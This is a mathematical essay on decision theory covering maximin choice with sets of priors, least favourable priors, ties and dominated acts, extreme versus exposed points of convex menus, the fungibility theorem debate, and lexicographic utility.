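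Two best acts f and g in a convex menu must also share a worst case. Let p be a distribution in C that gives their even mixture its lowest expected utility, m. The expected utilities of f and g under p average to m, and neither is below m, so both equal m. Conversely, if two acts of value m share a worst case, every mixture of them has expected utility m under that distribution, so no mixture can have a higher worst-case value. In the example, (2, 2) and A share the worst case p = 0.5. With every distribution allowed, A does worst at p = 0 and B at p = 1, so mixing them beats both.

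All the options in a convex menu can tie for the same reason. If the agent can choose only (2, 2), A and their mixtures, and C runs from 0.5 to 0.6, every option is worth 2.

### Least favourable priors

In the game against Murphy, the agent picks an act and Murphy then picks the worst distribution for it. Suppose instead that Murphy moves first and announces a distribution p in C. The agent responds with the act in K that has the highest expected utility under p, which we call M(p). Murphy therefore chooses p to minimize M(p).

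Moving second cannot hurt the agent. The minimax theorem shows that it does not help either, provided that K and C are both convex and compact (closed and bounded):

max over f in K of min over p in C of p·f = min over p in C of M(p).

Let v be this common value. A least favourable prior is a distribution p* in C with M(p*) = v. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) gives conditions for one to exist when there may be infinitely many states, using Sion's general minimax theorem (1958). With finitely many states, p·f is linear in both p and f, so a least favourable prior exists whenever K and C are compact and convex.

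*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the finite minimax theorem fails unless the menu includes mixtures. If the agent has only A and B, and C contains every distribution, the agent can guarantee only 1 by moving first. If Murphy moves first, the agent gets the larger of 1 + 2p and 3 − 2p, which is always at least 2. No distribution lowers the agent's best expected utility to the maximin value of 1, so there is no least favourable prior.

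When the theorem applies, every maximin act maximises expected utility under every least favourable prior. To prove this, let f be a maximin act and p* a least favourable prior. Because f has expected utility of at least v under every distribution in C, p*·f ≥ v. But no act in K has expected utility above M(p*) = v under p*. So p*·f = v, and f is one of the best acts under p*.

So if only one act is best under p*, that act is the only maximin act. (*Quantum Minimax Theorem* (2014) proves the corresponding results for choosing a quantum measurement.) For example, when C runs from 0.51 to 0.6, M(p) is 1 + 2p, which is lowest at p = 0.51. Only A is best under that prior, so A is the only maximin act, and we don't need to check the mixtures.

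A choice from one convex menu therefore cannot show that an agent uses the maximin rule. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but always chooses as if maximising it. In Ellsberg's bets, for example, with the full interval of values for q, the probability of black, q = 1/3 is a least favourable prior in both choices. An agent certain that q = 1/3 is indifferent in both, so it could happen to make the usual picks. But unlike a maximin agent, it would not pay extra to get them.

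Without mixtures, the act an agent chooses by the worst-case rule may not be best under any single distribution. Suppose an agent that allows every distribution must choose among (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). It chooses (1, 1), but under any single distribution one of the other two acts is worth at least 1.5. With mixtures it would choose (1.5, 1.5), the equal mixture of the first two acts, which is a best act when p = 0.5.

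### When the best act is unique

The maximin act is unique if only one act is best under a least favourable prior, but it can also be unique when several acts tie under that prior. When every distribution is allowed, the least favourable prior for A, B and their mixtures is p = 0.5. All the mixtures have an expected utility of 2 under that prior, but (2, 2) is the only maximin act.

The same prior is least favourable when C runs from 0.49 to 0.6, where the best act is unique, and when it runs from 0.5 to 0.6, where there is a tie. The difference comes from the rest of C. An act is maximin exactly when it is best under p* and p* is one of its own worst cases in C. The proof above shows that a maximin act f is best under p*. It also shows that p*·f = v, which is f's lowest expected utility over C, so p* is one of f's worst cases. Conversely, an act that meets both conditions has a worst-case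 expected utility of M(p*), which is v, so it is maximin. At p* = 0.5, all the mixtures are best. If C also contains 0.49, a mixture that favours A does worse there, and one that favours B does worse at 0.6, so only (2, 2) has p* as a worst case.

In some problems, such as forecasting with a logarithmic score, every prior has a single best act, which makes the maximin act unique whatever C is. The forecaster announces a probability q for state 1 and scores log q if state 1 occurs and log(1 − q) otherwise. Under a prior p, the only best announcement is q = p. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that under very general conditions the only maximin forecast for a closed convex C is the distribution in C with the highest entropy, the one that spreads its probability most evenly.

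For instance, if C runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the agent announces 0.6. With natural logarithms, this forecast has an expected score of about −0.67 at p = 0.6 and −0.59 at p = 0.8, so p = 0.6 is its worst case. Any other announcement, or any randomisation between announcements, has a lower expected score at p = 0.6.

The shape of the menu can also guarantee uniqueness. A full-dimensional convex menu is strictly convex if its boundary contains no straight segment, as with a disc but not a triangle. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) proves that a compact, full-dimensional convex set is strictly convex exactly when every non-zero linear function has only one maximiser on it. Expected utility under any prior is a linear function, so a strictly convex menu has one maximin act for every credal set. Every boundary point of such a menu is also exposed, meaning that it is the only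 maximiser of some linear function.

We can see this without a least favourable prior. If two different acts in a strictly convex menu both had the highest lower expectation, their even mixture would be at least as good and would lie in the menu's interior. The menu would then contain an act that gave slightly more utility than the mixture in every state, so its lower expectation would be above the highest in the menu, which is impossible.

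### How often a single prior leaves a tie

For a given compact convex menu, almost every prior has just one best act, so a prior drawn at random from a continuous density has zero probability of producing a tie. Bolte, Daniilidis and Lewis (2009), in *Generic identifiability and second-order sufficiency in tame convex optimization*, give the standard proof that almost every linear function has a unique maximiser on such a set. The result carries over to priors because multiplying a linear function by a positive number does not change where it is highest.

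The proof uses the function M, which is convex and therefore smooth at almost every prior. The best act is unique exactly where M is smooth. For A, B and their mixtures, M(p) is 3 − 2p up to p = 0.5 and 1 + 2p after that, so the only tie is at p = 0.5, where M has a kink.

Ties are rare under a prior fixed in advance but common under a least favourable prior. Murphy picks a prior in C where M is lowest, and a convex function often reaches its lowest point at a kink, where choices tie. Here, 0.5 is the least favourable prior for every interval that contains it.

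Most of those ties disappear under the maximin rule. With A, B and their mixtures, a credal interval longer than a single point leaves a tie only if one of its endpoints is exactly 0.5. Randomly drawn endpoints would almost never be exactly 0.5, but a credal set usually comes from a description of what the agent knows, and a description such as "at least as likely as not" puts an endpoint there.

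### Ties with dominated acts

Some ties are harder to accept because one act weakly dominates the other, meaning it gives at least as much utility in every state and more in at least one. For example, (1, 5) weakly dominates (1, 1), but if C contains the distribution that makes state 1 certain, both acts and all their mixtures have a lower expectation of 1. If the probability of state 1 instead ranges from 0 to 0.99 across C, (1, 5) has a lower expectation of 5 − 4 × 0.99 = 1.04 and is the only best act.

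This remedy works in general. If every distribution in C gives every state positive probability, no act in K that is weakly dominated by another act in K is a maximin act. Suppose g weakly dominates f, and let p be a distribution in C under which g has its lowest expected utility. Since p gives positive probability to a state where g has higher utility than f, p·g > p·f. The lowest expected utility of f is at most p·f, so it is below that of g, and f is not a maximin act.

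The condition has to hold for the closed set. An agent that knows only that state 2 is possible allows every p below 1. Closing this set adds p = 1, which brings back the tie. We also can't weaken the condition and still cover every menu. If some distribution in C gives a state probability zero, an act that yields 1 in every state ties with an act that yields 5 in that state and 1 in all the others.

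The maximin rule never ranks a dominated act above the act that dominates it. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) identifies the set of maximin acts by nine conditions, for an agent that considers only the worst state. One condition is that if an act is among the best, so is any act that weakly dominates it. An agent can therefore avoid (1, 1) by breaking the tie with a second criterion.

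With infinitely many states, every act may be dominated. In an example from Mosquera and colleagues, the states and the acts are both numbered by the integers, and act a has utility arctan(a − s) in state s. The arctangent function rises from −π/2 towards π/2 without reaching either, so act a + 1 is better than act a in every state. But every act's utility approaches −π/2 as s increases, so all the acts tie under the worst-case rule.

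Mosquera and colleagues defend such choices by arguing that a cautious agent is trying to avoid disasters, not to find the best act. This argument doesn't justify picking (1, 1) over (1, 5), because (1, 5) carries no extra risk of disaster.

### Savage's axioms and dominated acts

Expected utility with a single prior can also produce dominated ties. An agent certain of state 1 is indifferent between (1, 1) and (1, 5). With finitely many states, giving each one positive probability prevents these ties. Savage's theory of subjective probability doesn't allow this, because its axioms require infinitely many states and give each one probability zero.

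Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, shows that two acts can then tie even though one is better in every state. Suppose the states are the positive whole numbers, with a "uniform" probability that assigns 1/2 to the even numbers, 1/7 to the multiples of 7 and 0 to any finite set. An act with utility 1/n in state n is better in every state than an act whose utility is always 0. But for any positive number ε, the first act's utility exceeds ε in only finitely many states, which together have probability 0, so its expected utility is at most ε. Since this holds for every positive ε, its expected utility is 0 and the acts tie.

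This probability is finitely additive but not countably additive. The probabilities of two separate events add up as usual, but those of infinitely many events may not, since each state has probability 0 and all the states together have probability 1.

A 2026 essay, *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, extends the problem from particular examples to every preference that satisfies Savage's axioms. The results are joint work with Jingni Yang. The proof assumes Savage's seven postulates and his full domain, in which every set of states is an event and every function from states to consequences is an act. It also assumes that the consequences form an interval of real numbers. If the states are countably infinite, like the whole numbers, the proof needs no further assumptions. For larger state spaces, it also uses the axiom of constructibility, which the usual axioms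 of set theory neither prove nor refute. Under these assumptions, the agent is always indifferent between some two acts even though one never has a lower consequence than the other and has a higher one throughout an event of positive probability.

The proof starts from a consequence of Savage's axioms, that any event of positive probability contains a part with exactly half that probability. A single state has no such part, so its probability is zero. With countably many states, the whole space therefore splits into a sequence of pieces that each have probability zero. In the uncountable case, set theory provides an event of positive probability that splits in the same way. Suppose we improve an act on every piece, with utility gains that shrink towards zero along the sequence. The gains on any finite number of pieces add nothing to expected utility, because those pieces together have probability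 zero. If we set aside enough pieces from the start of the sequence, the gains on the rest are as small as we like, so the total gain in expected utility is zero.

The result does not cover every theory with a single prior. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, lists several ways to block the construction, including countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, and limits on the acts, consequences or states. Countable additivity is standard in most fields, but requiring it here means the agent can no longer assign a probability to every set of states, so it cannot evaluate every act.

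Even within Savage's theory, strict dominance fails only in limited ways. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, found that an agent never strictly prefers an act that is worse in every state, and that strict dominance holds among acts with finitely many outcomes. Wakker concluded that a bookmaker could still exploit the agent's indifference. The 2026 essay leaves this open because the answer depends on further assumptions about trade.

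These ties also matter less than the maximin tie. Stinchcombe points out that the better act's advantage in the whole-number example is smaller than any fixed amount with probability 1. In the maximin tie, (1, 5) is better than (1, 1) by 4 whenever state 2 occurs. If C contains every distribution, the agent treats the two acts as equally good even though it has no reason to think state 2 unlikely.

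## A menu with a curved edge: extreme points and exposed points

The acts (3, 1) and (1, 3) and their mixtures form a straight segment. Suppose further options make this segment one side of a larger menu whose boundary curves away at both ends. Take two discs of radius √2, centred at (0, 2) and (2, 0), and let K be their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. K has the outline of a running track. Its upper right edge is the segment from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The boundary continues from (1, 3) along an arc to the top of the first disc at (0, 3.41), and from (3, 1) along an arc to the rightmost point of the second at (3.41, 0).

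The act (1, 3) is not a mixture of other acts in K, yet no prior makes it the only best act. The segment is tangent to the arc there, so the boundary has no kink, and any prior that makes (1, 3) best makes every other act on the segment equally good.

### Extreme but not exposed

A point of a convex set is extreme if it is not a mixture of two other points of the set. An exposed point, as before, is the only point of the set that maximises some linear function, such as expected utility under a prior.

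Every exposed point is extreme. Suppose x is the only point where a linear function is highest, and x is a mixture of y and z. The function's value at x is then a weighted average of its values at y and z. Neither value can exceed the value at x, so both equal it. Since the function is highest only at x, y and z must both be x. Kukushkin (2026) gives this proof in *Hausdorff Dimension of the Set of Extreme Points*, along with a counterexample to the converse, a square with a half-disc on top. The two points where the arc meets the sides of the square are extreme. Neither point is exposed, because the only line that touches the shape there without cutting through it runs along a whole side of the square.

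The corner (1, 3) of K behaves in the same way. We can show that it is extreme by using the sum f₁ + f₂ of an act's two entries. The maximum sum on each disc is 4, reached at (1, 3) on one disc and at (3, 1) on the other. So no act in K has a sum above 4, and only the acts on the segment between these two points have a sum of exactly 4. If (1, 3) were a mixture of two acts in K, both would need a sum of 4 and so would lie on the segment. Every act on the segment has a first entry of at least 1, so the first entries of the two acts can average to 1 only if both are 1, which makes both acts (1, 3).

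The corner (1, 3) is not exposed. Suppose a linear function af₁ + bf₂, with a and b not both zero, is highest on K at the corner. K contains the disc centred at (0, 2), so the function is also highest at (1, 3) among the acts in that disc. A linear function is highest on a disc at the edge point that lies in the direction (a, b) from the centre. The direction from (0, 2) to (1, 3) is (1, 1), so a and b are equal and positive, and the function is a multiple of f₁ + f₂. That sum is constant along the segment, so the corner is not the only point where the function is highest.

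The corner is a best act only when p, the probability of state 1, is 0.5, and then it ties with the rest of the segment.

| p | Best acts in K | Their expected utility | Expected utility of (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.784, 3.177) | 2.2198 | 2.2 |
| 0.49 | (0.980, 3.020) | 2.0202 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | every act from (1, 3) to (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.51 | (3.020, 0.980) | 2.0202 | 1.98 |

As p rises towards 0.5, the best act moves down the upper arc towards the corner. Once p passes 0.5, the best act is on the other arc, beyond (3, 1).

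### The same shape among lotteries

Changing the utility function doesn't help either. To see this, we can turn K into a menu of lotteries over three outcomes, X, Y and Z. The act (f₁, f₂) becomes the lottery that gives X with probability (f₁ + 2)/10, Y with probability (f₂ + 2)/10, and Z otherwise. The corner becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and the other end of the segment becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

For any utilities of X, Y and Z, expected utility is a linear function on this menu, up to a constant. It can be highest at the corner only if X and Y have the same utility, and then every lottery on the segment is equally good. An agent that maximises expected utility may pick the corner, but it can't strictly prefer the corner to everything else on the menu. An agent with that strict preference must violate at least one of the VNM axioms.

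An agent that satisfies all four axioms and prefers the corner to the other end of the segment will prefer some point on the arc to the corner. The lotteries at the two ends of the segment both give X and Y at least 0.3 each and Z 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to Y at the corner and to X at the other end, so by independence the agent prefers Y to X. A short step from the corner along the arc moves 0.01 of probability from X to Y, which the agent likes, and 0.0005 from each of X and Y to Z, which it dislikes. A step a tenth as long moves 0.001 from X to Y but only 0.000005 from each of them to Z. The gain shrinks in proportion to the step and the loss in proportion to its square, so however slightly the agent prefers Y to X, a short enough step is an improvement. An agent that stops at the corner must give up independence, or give up continuity and let any increase in the chance of Z outweigh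 any swap of X for Y.

### Why finite menus don't have this problem

If a menu consists of finitely many acts and their mixtures, it is a polytope, and every extreme point of a polytope is exposed. Let x be an extreme point. It is one of the original acts, because every other act on the menu is a mixture of them. Let Q be the set of all mixtures of the remaining original acts. Since x is extreme, Q doesn't contain it. Q is also closed and convex, so some linear function is higher at x than anywhere in Q. Every other act on the menu is a mixture of x and an act in Q, with positive weight on the act in Q, so the function is lower there than at x.

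This proof needs a gap between x and Q, and the curved menu has none because the arc contains acts as close to (1, 3) as we like. Suppose we replace the arc with evenly spaced acts along it, starting at (1, 3), and their mixtures. If neighbouring acts are 45 degrees apart, the corner is the only best act for every p between 0.293 and 0.5. The range shrinks to between 0.478 and 0.5 with acts every 5 degrees, and to between 0.4956 and 0.5 with acts every degree, while with the complete arc there is no p for which the corner is the only best act.

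The difference matters to people who write planning software that combines several goals into one weighted sum. Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, use the example of a robot that has to reach a goal five cells away and starts with five units of time. Each step takes one unit. A fast step covers two cells and breaks the robot with probability 0.3, while a slow step covers one cell and breaks it with probability 0.05. The designer wants a high chance of arrival and plenty of time left over. Three unrandomised plans are worth considering:

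| Fast steps in the plan | Expected time left | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 0.49 |

Suppose the designer wants an average of about 2.1 units of time left and a 0.74 chance of arrival. The plan with one fast step is the only best plan when time has weight 0.1 and arrival has weight 0.9. The plan with two fast steps is the only best plan when the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Software that can maximise a single quantity can therefore find both plans, and choosing between them at random, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, achieves what the designer wants.

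The method is reliable here because the robot can reach only finitely many states, which makes the set of achievable results a polytope. When a program can reach infinitely many states, the set may have a corner like (1, 3), and Verscht and colleagues construct a program whose set has one. Any weighted sum that is highest at such a corner is equally high at some other point in the set, so software that maximises the sum may return a different plan.

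A set with infinitely many corners can still have all its extreme points exposed. In another of their examples, a gambler cares about both winnings and how long the game lasts. Each gamble adds 1 to the winnings with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses everything and ends the game. The corners of the achievable set converge to the result of never stopping, which is an average of three rounds and no winnings. That limit is exposed too, because every other result in the set has a lower average number of rounds.

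### Every extreme point is almost exposed

The corner of K is not exposed, but exposed points come as close to it as we like. In the first table, the best act is 0.02 away from the corner in each state when p = 0.49, and it gets closer as p approaches 0.5. Straszewicz proved in 1935 that every extreme point of a compact convex set is either exposed or a limit of exposed points. *Quantum Fidelities, Their Duals, And Convex Analysis* (2014) states the theorem for any closed convex set, including unbounded ones.

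To prove that a compact set in finitely many dimensions has an exposed point, let c be any point and let x be a point of the set as far from c as possible. The set lies inside the ball centered at c with x on its boundary. The linear function that increases in the direction from c to x reaches its maximum on that ball only at x, so x is exposed.

Now let E be the smallest closed convex set that contains all the exposed points, and suppose some point y of the original set is outside E. Some large ball contains E but not y. The point of the original set farthest from the ball's centre is then also outside the ball, and so outside E. But we have just seen that a farthest point is exposed, so it must be in E. This contradiction shows that E is the whole set. *Compact convex sets that admit a lower semicontinuous strictly convex function* (2015) extends this result to some infinite-dimensional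 sets.

*Extreme points of matrix convex sets and their spanning properties* (2024) explains that the last step uses a theorem by Milman. If the mixtures of some collection of points, together with the limits of those mixtures, fill a compact convex set, then every extreme point of the set is in the collection or is a limit of points in it. Applying this to the exposed points gives Straszewicz's theorem.

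For most practical purposes, an agent that wants (1, 3) can use p = 0.49 and settle for (0.980, 3.020), which gives it 0.02 less in state 1 and 0.02 more in state 2. The corner is a problem mainly for the claim that utilities and probabilities can explain every definite choice exactly.

### What the maximin rule chooses

A set of priors gives a different answer, but it doesn't rescue the corner. Suppose p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected utility of an act is the average of its two entries plus (p − 0.5)(f₁ − f₂), so its lower expectation is

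(f₁ + f₂)/2 − |f₁ − f₂|/10.

The average is at most 2 and reaches 2 only on the segment. The amount we subtract is zero only when the two entries are equal. So (2, 2) is the only maximin act, and the corner has value 1.8. Since (2, 2) is the midpoint of the segment, it isn't an extreme point of K, so no single prior could make it the only best act.

Could some other credal set make (1, 3) the only choice? With two states, C is an interval from a to b of possible values for p, the probability of the first state. The expected utility of an act is f₂ + p(f₁ − f₂), so if f₁ is smaller than f₂, the worst case is p = b. Since f₁ is smaller than f₂ at (1, 3) and at every act near it, the rule maximises the linear function bf₁ + (1 − b)f₂ there.

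Suppose the corner is a maximin act. Then no nearby act has a higher value of this function. No distant act does either, because if g did, a mixture of the corner with a little of g would be nearby and better. So the function is highest on K at the corner, which we know requires b = 0.5. But then every act from (1, 3) to (2, 2) also has its worst case at p = 0.5 and is worth 2, so the corner can tie for best but is never the only maximin act.

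| Range of p | Maximin acts | Their value | Value of (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.49 | (0.980, 3.020) | 2.0202 | 2.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | every act from (1, 3) to (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | (2, 2) | 2 | 1.8 |

The same argument shows that, in any convex menu with two states, a unique maximin act whose entries differ is an exposed point. An act can be the unique maximin choice without being the unique best choice under any prior only if it lies on the diagonal, where f₁ = f₂ and the worst case switches from one end of C to the other.

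So the corner's position matters as well as its shape. If every act's utility in state 1 were 2 higher, the corner would become (3, 3) and the segment would run from there to (5, 1). With p from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent would choose only (3, 3). The change would not affect the choice of an agent with a single prior, because it adds 2p to the expected utility of every act.

### Extreme and exposed priors

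The credal set is convex too, and the worst case for an act is a point of C where a linear function is lowest. At least one such point is always extreme, so an agent can calculate every lower expectation from the extreme points of C alone. With two states these are the ends of the interval, and both are exposed. (A least favourable prior, the one that Murphy would announce before the agent chooses, can be anywhere in C. For K and the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 it is 0.5.)

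With three states, C can have a curved edge. We can reuse the region of lotteries by reading its points as distributions over three states, with a corner at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). By the earlier argument with the signs reversed, an act has its lowest expected utility at that corner only if it gives the same utility in states 1 and 2 and at least as much in state 3. The act (0, 0, 1) is an example. Its expected utility is the probability of state 3, which has its lowest value in C, 0.2, all along the straight edge. So no act has the corner as its only worst case, and removing that distribution from C would not change any lower expectation.

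By Straszewicz's theorem, we could go further and keep only the exposed points of C without changing any maximin choice. If their expected utilities have no minimum, we would use the infimum instead. Ties for the worst case are also as rare as ties under a randomly drawn prior, so an arbitrarily small change to an act's utilities can give it a single worst prior.

Non-exposed points do matter for recovering probabilities from strict preferences. In *Exposing Some Points of Interest About Non-Exposed Points of Desirability*, Van Camp and Seidenfeld study the gambles that an agent strictly prefers to doing nothing, where a gamble is an act that can have negative payoffs. They ask when these are exactly the gambles whose expected utility is positive under every distribution in some set.

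One way to fail is to treat a coin as infinitesimally biased toward heads. Suppose the agent wants every gamble with positive expected utility under a fair coin, and also wants zero-expectation gambles that pay more on heads, such as (1, −1). No real-valued probability of heads gives this pattern. A continuity condition rules it out by requiring that the sum of a wanted gamble and a limit of wanted gambles is also wanted. Here (−1, 1) is a limit of wanted gambles, but adding it to (1, −1) gives (0, 0), which is the same as doing nothing, so it isn't wanted.

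With three states this condition is not enough, as an example by Cozman (2018) shows. The wanted gambles form a cone, because the agent also wants any sum or positive multiple of gambles it wants. Suppose the cone's cross-section is shaped like K, and the agent wants the gambles inside the cone and those on its flat side, except for the gamble at the corner. To exclude that gamble, a set of distributions would have to include one that gives it an expected utility of zero. But the only distribution that does so also gives zero to every gamble on the flat side, so it excludes gambles the agent wants. Van Camp and Seidenfeld prove that once the continuity condition holds, only a non-exposed edge of this kind can prevent a set of distributions from representing the agent.

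### The fungibility theorem

The two entries of an act can also stand for two things the agent values, such as its own expected welfare and its family's, with weights in place of probabilities. Nisan's *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this reading to argue that an agent should maximise expected utility even if it doesn't already accept the VNM axioms. The theorem, which Nisan credits to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong, concerns an agent that can randomise among policies and cares about the expected amounts of several values. A policy is a Pareto optimum if no other policy gives more of one value without giving less of another. Every Pareto optimum maximises some weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights. (At least one weight has to be positive, or every policy would maximise the sum.)

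The proof is a separation argument. The achievable combinations of values form a convex set, and so do the combinations that improve on the Pareto optimum in every value. These sets don't overlap, so a line separates them, or a hyperplane if there are more than two values. Its coefficients are the weights.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that a Pareto optimum maximises some weighted sum, not that maximising that sum leads to the same optimum. On K, the corner (1, 3) is a Pareto optimum and maximises f₁ + f₂, but an agent that maximises f₁ + f₂ can also end up at (3, 1) or anywhere in between. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) proves a version that holds in both directions for closed convex sets, but it needs a sequence of weighted sums, each maximised over the points still tied after the previous one.

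The gap affects Nisan's practical advice that an agent whose policy isn't optimal can pick suitable weights, maximise the weighted sum, and get more of what it values without sacrificing anything. Suppose the agent's current policy gives (1.9, 1.9). The Pareto optima that improve on it lie on the segment between (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9), and the agent can reach them only with equal weights. But with equal weights (3, 1) has the same sum, and choosing it would cut the second value almost in half. With any other weights the agent moves to one of the arcs, where one of the values is below 1. So no weighted sum guarantees the improvement unless the agent also has a way to break ties.

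A commenter raised a different worry with an example about food and water. Suppose a person's survival in days is roughly the smaller of their units of food and units of water, and they can have either 1000 units of one or 100 units of each. Maximizing a weighted sum means taking the 1000 units, and the person dies after about a day instead of living for more than 100. Nisan answered that food and water don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The agent must want the highest expected amount of each value when the others are held fixed, but someone with 3 units of water and no food would rather have 3 units of food than an even chance of 7. This is a fair reply, but it excludes many things people would naturally list as values. The commenter doubted that a person's own happiness and total happiness would qualify.

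### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai objected that a decision procedure has to choose from many menus. It can pick a Pareto optimum from each one and still not be equivalent to maximising any single weighted sum, because different menus may require different weights to account for its choices.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains over some fallback, here (0, 0). On K, the product is highest at (2, 2), which maximises a weighted sum of the two values only if the weights are equal. On the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the product is highest at (2, 1), where the second value needs twice the weight of the first. Using the triangle's weights on K would lead to about (0.63, 3.26), and using equal weights on the triangle would lead to (4, 0).

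Nisan replied that an agent with a prior over the menus it will face makes only one choice, which procedure to follow. Each procedure gives an expected amount of each value, and the theorem applies to those amounts. Suppose K and the triangle are equally likely. Bargaining separately on each menu gives an average of (2, 1.5). An agent that maximises 0.49f₁ + 0.51f₂ on both menus gets (0.980, 3.020) from K and (4, 0) from the triangle, an average of (2.49, 1.51), which is more of both values. So a procedure that is Pareto optimal on every menu may not be Pareto optimal on average.

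The next reply, drawing on a comment by another user, Benja, was that the agent can bargain over the whole plan at the start instead of over each menu as it comes. In this example, that gives an average of about (2.39, 1.59), a Pareto optimum with weights of roughly 0.4 and 0.6. But the weights now depend on the agent's prior. They would have been equal if it had been certain of facing K, and 1/3 and 2/3 if it had been certain of the triangle. Nisan added a note to the post accepting that the suitable weights depend on the agent's beliefs, and that it isn't clear whether to use its present or earlier beliefs.

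Wei Dai also questioned what the weighted sum is for. To find the weights, the agent may first have to choose a point by another method, such as bargaining, and read the weights off the slope of the boundary there. A machine that maximises expected utility with those weights then only recomputes the agent's answer. On K it may return a different point, because bargaining picks (2, 2), where the slope gives equal weights, but (3, 1) also maximises f₁ + f₂.

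## Breaking the tie with a second criterion: giving up continuity

An agent can choose exactly (1, 3) on the curved menu if it uses two criteria in order. It first maximises f₁ + f₂, which leaves every act from (1, 3) to (3, 1) tied. It then maximises f₂ among those acts, and f₂ is highest only at (1, 3). A list of utilities used in this way is called a lexicographic utility. Each entry matters only if two acts tie on all the earlier ones.

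Both criteria are positive multiples of expected utilities. If p is the probability of state 1, the first criterion uses p = 0.5 and the second uses p = 0. Together they act like a prior with p infinitesimally below 0.5.

This agent prefers (1, 3) to (3, 1), and (3, 1) to (1, 1), but it violates continuity because no blend of (1, 3) and (1, 1) is exactly as good as (3, 1). Any blend that gives (1, 1) positive weight has a sum below 4, so it is worse than (3, 1). With no weight on (1, 1), the blend is just (1, 3), which is better than (3, 1).

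### Hausner's theorem

Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the VNM axioms other than continuity can be represented by lexicographic utilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the result. For lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a finite list of utility functions u₁, …, u_d such that L ≽ M exactly when L's list of expected utilities is at least as high as M's in lexicographic order. If continuity also holds, one utility function is enough.

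These preferences satisfy independence for the same reason ordinary expected utility does. When we mix L and M with a third lottery, the third lottery's terms cancel at every level, so mixing doesn't change the first level at which L and M differ or which of them is ahead there.

For the converse, each preference L ≻ M gives a direction, from M to L, that the agent likes. By independence, the agent likes that direction from any starting point, and also likes the sum of any two directions it likes. The liked directions therefore form a convex cone that does not contain zero. Some plane through zero has the whole cone on one side, possibly touching it, and this plane gives the utility function u₁. The agent likes every direction in which u₁ rises. Only the directions along the plane remain, and they form a space with one dimension fewer, where the same argument gives u₂. The process ends when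 no directions are left or the agent is indifferent among all that remain.

The list is less tightly fixed than a single utility function. We can still rescale each utility by a positive number and add a constant, but we can also add any multiple of the utilities above it. On the curved menu, f₂ − f₁ would work as well as f₂ for the second criterion, because it equals 2f₂ minus the first criterion, f₁ + f₂, which is the same for all the acts that the second criterion compares.

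### Reaching every extreme point

A single linear function can pick out only the exposed points of a menu. If the menu is a compact convex set in finitely many dimensions, a list of linear functions, each breaking the ties left by the ones before it, can pick out any extreme point but no other point.

Suppose x is the only lexicographic optimum for some list of linear functions, and x is a mixture of two points y and z in the set. As in the proof that exposed points are extreme, the first function must have the same value at all three points. So y and z are still tied with x after the first function, and the same reasoning applies to the second function and so on down the list. Both y and z are therefore optimal. Since x is the only optimum, y and z both equal x, so x is extreme.

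Suppose x is an extreme point of a set K that has more than one point. Then x can't be in the interior of K (relative to the line, plane or larger space that K spans), because every interior point is the midpoint of a short segment in K. So x is on the boundary, and some linear function that is not constant on K reaches its maximum over K at x. The points of K where the function is highest form a smaller compact convex set, called a face, and x is still extreme in the face because the face is part of K. The face also has a lower dimension than K, since the function is constant on the face but not on K. If the face has more than one point, we repeat the argument inside it with a second function. Each step lowers the dimension, so we reach x alone in at most as many steps as K has dimensions. On the curved menu, the first step leads to the segment and the second to its end.

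Since (2, 2) is the midpoint of the segment, no list of linear criteria makes it the only best act. The same is true of the acts that improve on (1.9, 1.9) in both values. Linear tie-breakers therefore don't fix the advice to maximise a weighted sum, because they lead the agent to choose (1, 3) or (3, 1) instead.

### Why a continuous order has ties

A lexicographic order with enough levels never ties two different lotteries. For example, an agent might compare lotteries over outcomes X, Y and Z first by the probability of X and then by the probability of Y. If two lotteries match on both, they also give Z the same probability, so they are the same lottery. With n outcomes, n − 1 levels are enough. On any compact menu, convex or not, this agent has exactly one best lottery.

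No continuous order can do this with three or more outcomes. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is not indifferent between any two of X, Y and Z. Then some labelling of the outcomes gives X ≻ Y ≻ Z. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between Y for certain and some blend of X and Z. These are different lotteries, so the agent has a tie. (With only two outcomes there need not be one, because the agent can rank lotteries by the chance of the better outcome.)

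This proof doesn't use independence, so giving up independence while keeping continuity can't remove every tie between pairs. It can, however, make some mixture of the tied lotteries better than either of them. With independence, every mixture of Y and the blend is exactly as good as Y, so a menu of those mixtures has no single best lottery.

### What the second criterion costs

Suppose someone adds the act (3.001, 1) to the curved menu. Its sum is 4.001, so the agent switches to it from (1, 3). The switch raises the first criterion by 0.001 and lowers the second from 3 to 1, and the agent would still make it if the gain were a millionth as large. A lower criterion matters only when the higher ones tie exactly, and exact ties are rare under a prior fixed in advance.

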